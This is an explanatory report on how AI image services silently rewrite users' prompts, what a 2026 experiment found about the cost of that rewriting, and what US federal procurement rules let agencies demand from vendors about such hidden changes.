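### Who can read OpenAI's rewritten prompts

OpenAI gives developers two ways to use its image models, and they differ in what the developer can see. One is the Responses API, where a general language model such as GPT-6 Astra takes the request and calls the image model as a tool. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, the language model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance". The developer can read the new wording in the `revised_prompt` field.

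The guide's example is a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", in which either animal could be wearing the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". A revised prompt can specify a doctor's sex or ancestry in the same way when the user's request leaves it open.

The guide's explanation of revised prompts doesn't mention a way to turn the revision off. A developer can instruct the language model to pass the prompt on unchanged, but it may still make some changes, as researchers found when they tried this with DALL·E 3.

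The other route is the Image API, which takes a prompt for the image model directly. OpenAI's *Images*, the reference page for that API, lists `revised_prompt` but describes it as "Not returned by GPT image models", the only image models OpenAI still offers there. Perhaps nothing rewrites the prompt, or perhaps something does and the developer can't see the result. OpenAI describes the field as one for models that "support prompt revision", which makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't confirm it.

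Microsoft is clearer about its own cloud service, where prompt rewriting, which it calls "prompt transformation", isn't applied to models that don't return the field. It was also more open about why it rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3, giving "more diverse" images as one goal. OpenAI's current guide mentions only performance, so a developer can't tell from it whether the rewriter has any rule about people.

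OpenAI returns the rewritten prompt in a field of the data it sends to the developer's software, so someone using an app built on its models sees that prompt only if the app displays it.

In 2025, Google's cloud service gave developers more control over at least one family of models, Imagen. A setting called `enhancePrompt` rewrote prompts by default, but developers could turn it off. The service could also return the rewritten text. The setting did not help people using the Gemini chatbot.

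### Using rewritten prompts as evidence

Testers can count the traits in rewritten prompts without labelling faces or using a classifier. If the software turns "a doctor" into "a South Asian woman in a white coat", the added traits are visible in the text. A tester could collect 100 rewritten prompts for the same request and use their wording to estimate the rewriter's target distribution.

Microsoft warns that the rewriter's wording varies from run to run, so reading one rewritten prompt isn't enough to reveal hidden changes. If a rule adds an ancestry to half of all requests, a tester who reads one prompt has a 50% chance of missing it. With five prompts, the chance falls to about 3%. The tester still has to check the pictures, since the image model may ignore an added word or apply it to the wrong person, as happened with OpenAI's violinist.

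Testers also need to save the rewritten prompts when they collect the pictures. OpenAI retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026 and shut down GPT Image 1, the model in Gupta and Brown's small trial, on 23 October. As a result, nobody can now repeat the DoFaiR experiment through OpenAI's interface to see what the rewriter added to the basic prompts. Unless someone kept the original responses, those additions will probably remain unknown.

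### What hidden rewriting cost users in an experiment

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how automatic prompt rewriting affects people who know exactly what picture they want. They showed each of 1,893 participants one of fifteen target pictures and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and those whose best picture was in the top fifth earned a bonus of twice their basic pay.

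The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three systems:

- DALL·E 2, which used the prompt as written
- DALL·E 3 with its usual rewriting by GPT-4
- DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone

Participants did not know which system they had or that software might change their prompts. To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten pictures from it and used CLIP to measure how closely they resembled the target.

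In a second experiment, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont. The logos had no target to match, so the researchers had a language model compare them in pairs and calculated a quality score from the comparisons. This table shows the lead that Jahani and colleagues report for DALL·E 3 over DALL·E 2 in both tasks. The two rows use different scales.

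| Task | Lead with rewriting suppressed | Lead with usual rewriting | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a picture | 0.0164 | 0.0069 | −58% (−76% to −40%) |
| Design a logo | 0.8075 | 0.8337 | +3.2% (−5.6% to +12.1%) |

Rewriting removed more than half of the newer model's advantage when people had a fixed target, but made no clear difference when they didn't. Whether a rewriter does harm can evidently depend on the task.

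The 58% loss is small in absolute terms. DALL·E 3's whole lead in the copying task was only 0.19 standard deviations, so rewriting prompts reduced that lead by about 0.11. The measured loss might have been larger if rewriting could have been fully turned off, because GPT-4 still changed some prompts after the researchers told it not to.

The study also didn't isolate the effect of diversity rules, so it is a mistake to quote the 58% as the loss they cause. The target pictures came from business and marketing, graphic design and architectural photography. When the researchers read the rewritten prompts, they found added details and altered phrasing that didn't fit the target.

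The experiment also didn't test disclosure, since no group saw the rewritten prompts. Another result suggests that seeing them might have helped. About half of DALL·E 3's lead in the copying task came from people adapting their prompts to the better model, mostly by trial and error. Trial and error is harder when the rewriting is hidden, because a user who changes one word can't tell whether the new picture reflects that word or something the software added.

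### Would people use a control?

Recommender systems provide some evidence of how people use such settings. In 2015, the University of Minnesota group that runs MovieLens let users adjust how popular or recent their recommended movies were. People rated the adjusted lists much more highly than the originals, and their choices varied so much that no single default would have suited them all.

The same group also let people switch between recommendation algorithms. About a quarter of users did, and most of them switched only a few times before settling on one. That is a respectable share for an optional feature, but the rest kept the developers' default.

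These controls were for films, and the person who chose the setting was also the person it affected. Someone who sets the mix of doctors shown in a careers leaflet is choosing for its readers and, in a sense, for the people depicted. The experiments support letting users adjust the output, but they don't show that users would choose settings that other people consider fair.

The film experiment by Alves and colleagues suggests that a control does little good if people don't know there is anything to adjust. An image product could show a line under the picture, such as "You asked for a doctor. We added: a woman in her fifties, of Korean descent." Users who wanted variety could keep the added details, and those who had someone else in mind could correct them.

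Turning off a rewriter only restores the image model's own tendencies, so an off switch labeled "No diversity adjustment" may wrongly suggest that the output is neutral. "Use my exact words" would be a more accurate label.

### What US agencies can ask vendors to reveal

A large buyer can demand information that an ordinary user can't. Memorandum M-26-04, the guidance that Vought issued in December 2025 to carry out Executive Order 14319, sets a minimum for federal purchases of language models. An agency must ask the vendor for:

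- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the order's principles

The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the memo doesn't ban any particular model and only requires vendors to supply information. This slightly understates the memo, in which Vought also tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

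The minimum documents could easily omit a diversity layer. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 and Google's recent image cards don't describe one, so an agency could collect every required document and learn nothing about what determines the kinds of people the product draws. User reports would reveal false pictures of popes, but they would rarely reveal that the product draws a narrow range of people as doctors.

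Agencies may ask for more if their planned use calls for it. These optional requests are the ones most relevant to hidden changes:

| Optional request | What it could reveal about pictures of people |
|---|---|
| System-level prompts | A rule for adding sex or ancestry, and how it treats uncertain history |
| Training steps that affect factuality | Fine-tuning towards a chosen mix of people |
| Results and methods of bias tests | Whether the vendor tested open and constrained requests separately |
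| Changes made by a reseller | Extra instructions, filters or fine-tuning that the original developer didn't add |

The memo's example of a bias test is a pair of prompts on political topics. An agency buying an image tool would have to ask for a more suitable test, such as matched requests for US senators in 1850 and 2025. The memo doesn't list the rewritten prompt for each request, but its list is only illustrative, so an agency could still ask for rewritten prompts, or for results with the rewriting on and off.

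Even the minimum applies to image tools only "where practicable". National security systems are exempt from the guidance, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it there too. Agencies also don't have to apply it to models they get under a free, open-source licence, but they should check those models before use. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending those contracts.

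Even buyers who press for information may not get all of it. Under the memo, agencies should avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memo also acknowledges that a reseller may know less than the developer. It expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its date, unless the budget director decides otherwise.

### From guidance to contract terms

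Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026), which carries out the memo, is dated 8 May. The Pentagon's guidance followed on 20 October, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

John Tenaglia, the Pentagon official who signed that guidance, called compliance mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the three templates he supplied to the purchase and its level of risk. The office that needs the product uses the first template to select which transparency requirements apply. The second provides standard wording that tells bidders which documents to submit, and the third provides wording for the contract itself. Whether a vendor has to reveal its hidden instructions may therefore depend on what that office selects at the start.

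The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, has tried to write a common clause. Its first draft, from March 2026, would have overridden sellers' own terms on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). After industry objected strongly, the GSA published a narrower draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two drafts.

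Both drafts require contractors to follow the order's principles, though the second drops a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Several parts of the June draft would affect what a buyer learns about a diversity layer:

- The clause applies only when a language model processes government data, and it exempts models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. A picture generator inside a word processor might therefore escape it.
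- It gives separate duties to the company that adapts a model for a particular use, including through system prompts. This matters because the company that adds a diversity rule may not be the one that trained the model.
- Contractors don't have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. A vendor might argue that its hidden instructions are a trade secret, which would undercut the memo's optional request for them.
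- Before a contractor can owe the costs of removing a system, the government must give written notice of the violation and a chance to fix it. It must also share enough information for the contractor to understand the finding.

The last of these is useful for accuracy as well as fairness to the vendor. An official who objects to a picture would have to explain what was wrong with it, and the vendor could then try to reproduce the fault.

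Industry groups have objected more to the clause's reach and cost than to the idea of safeguards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) opens by commending the GSA's effort to establish safeguards. In August, the contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the June draft's narrower licence and its protection of contractors' intellectual property, but wanted a clearer scope, narrower terms on data ownership, a phased start and less paperwork.

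PSC also said that the duties contractors must pass down to developers of open-weight models are unworkable. These developers publish their models for anyone to download and may have no contract with the company that sells the model to the government. The seller can disclose the instructions it wrote, but may be unable to make the developer explain what the model learned in training.

The GSA presented the June text as a draft for comment before any further action, which could be formal rulemaking or a deviation from its existing purchasing rules.
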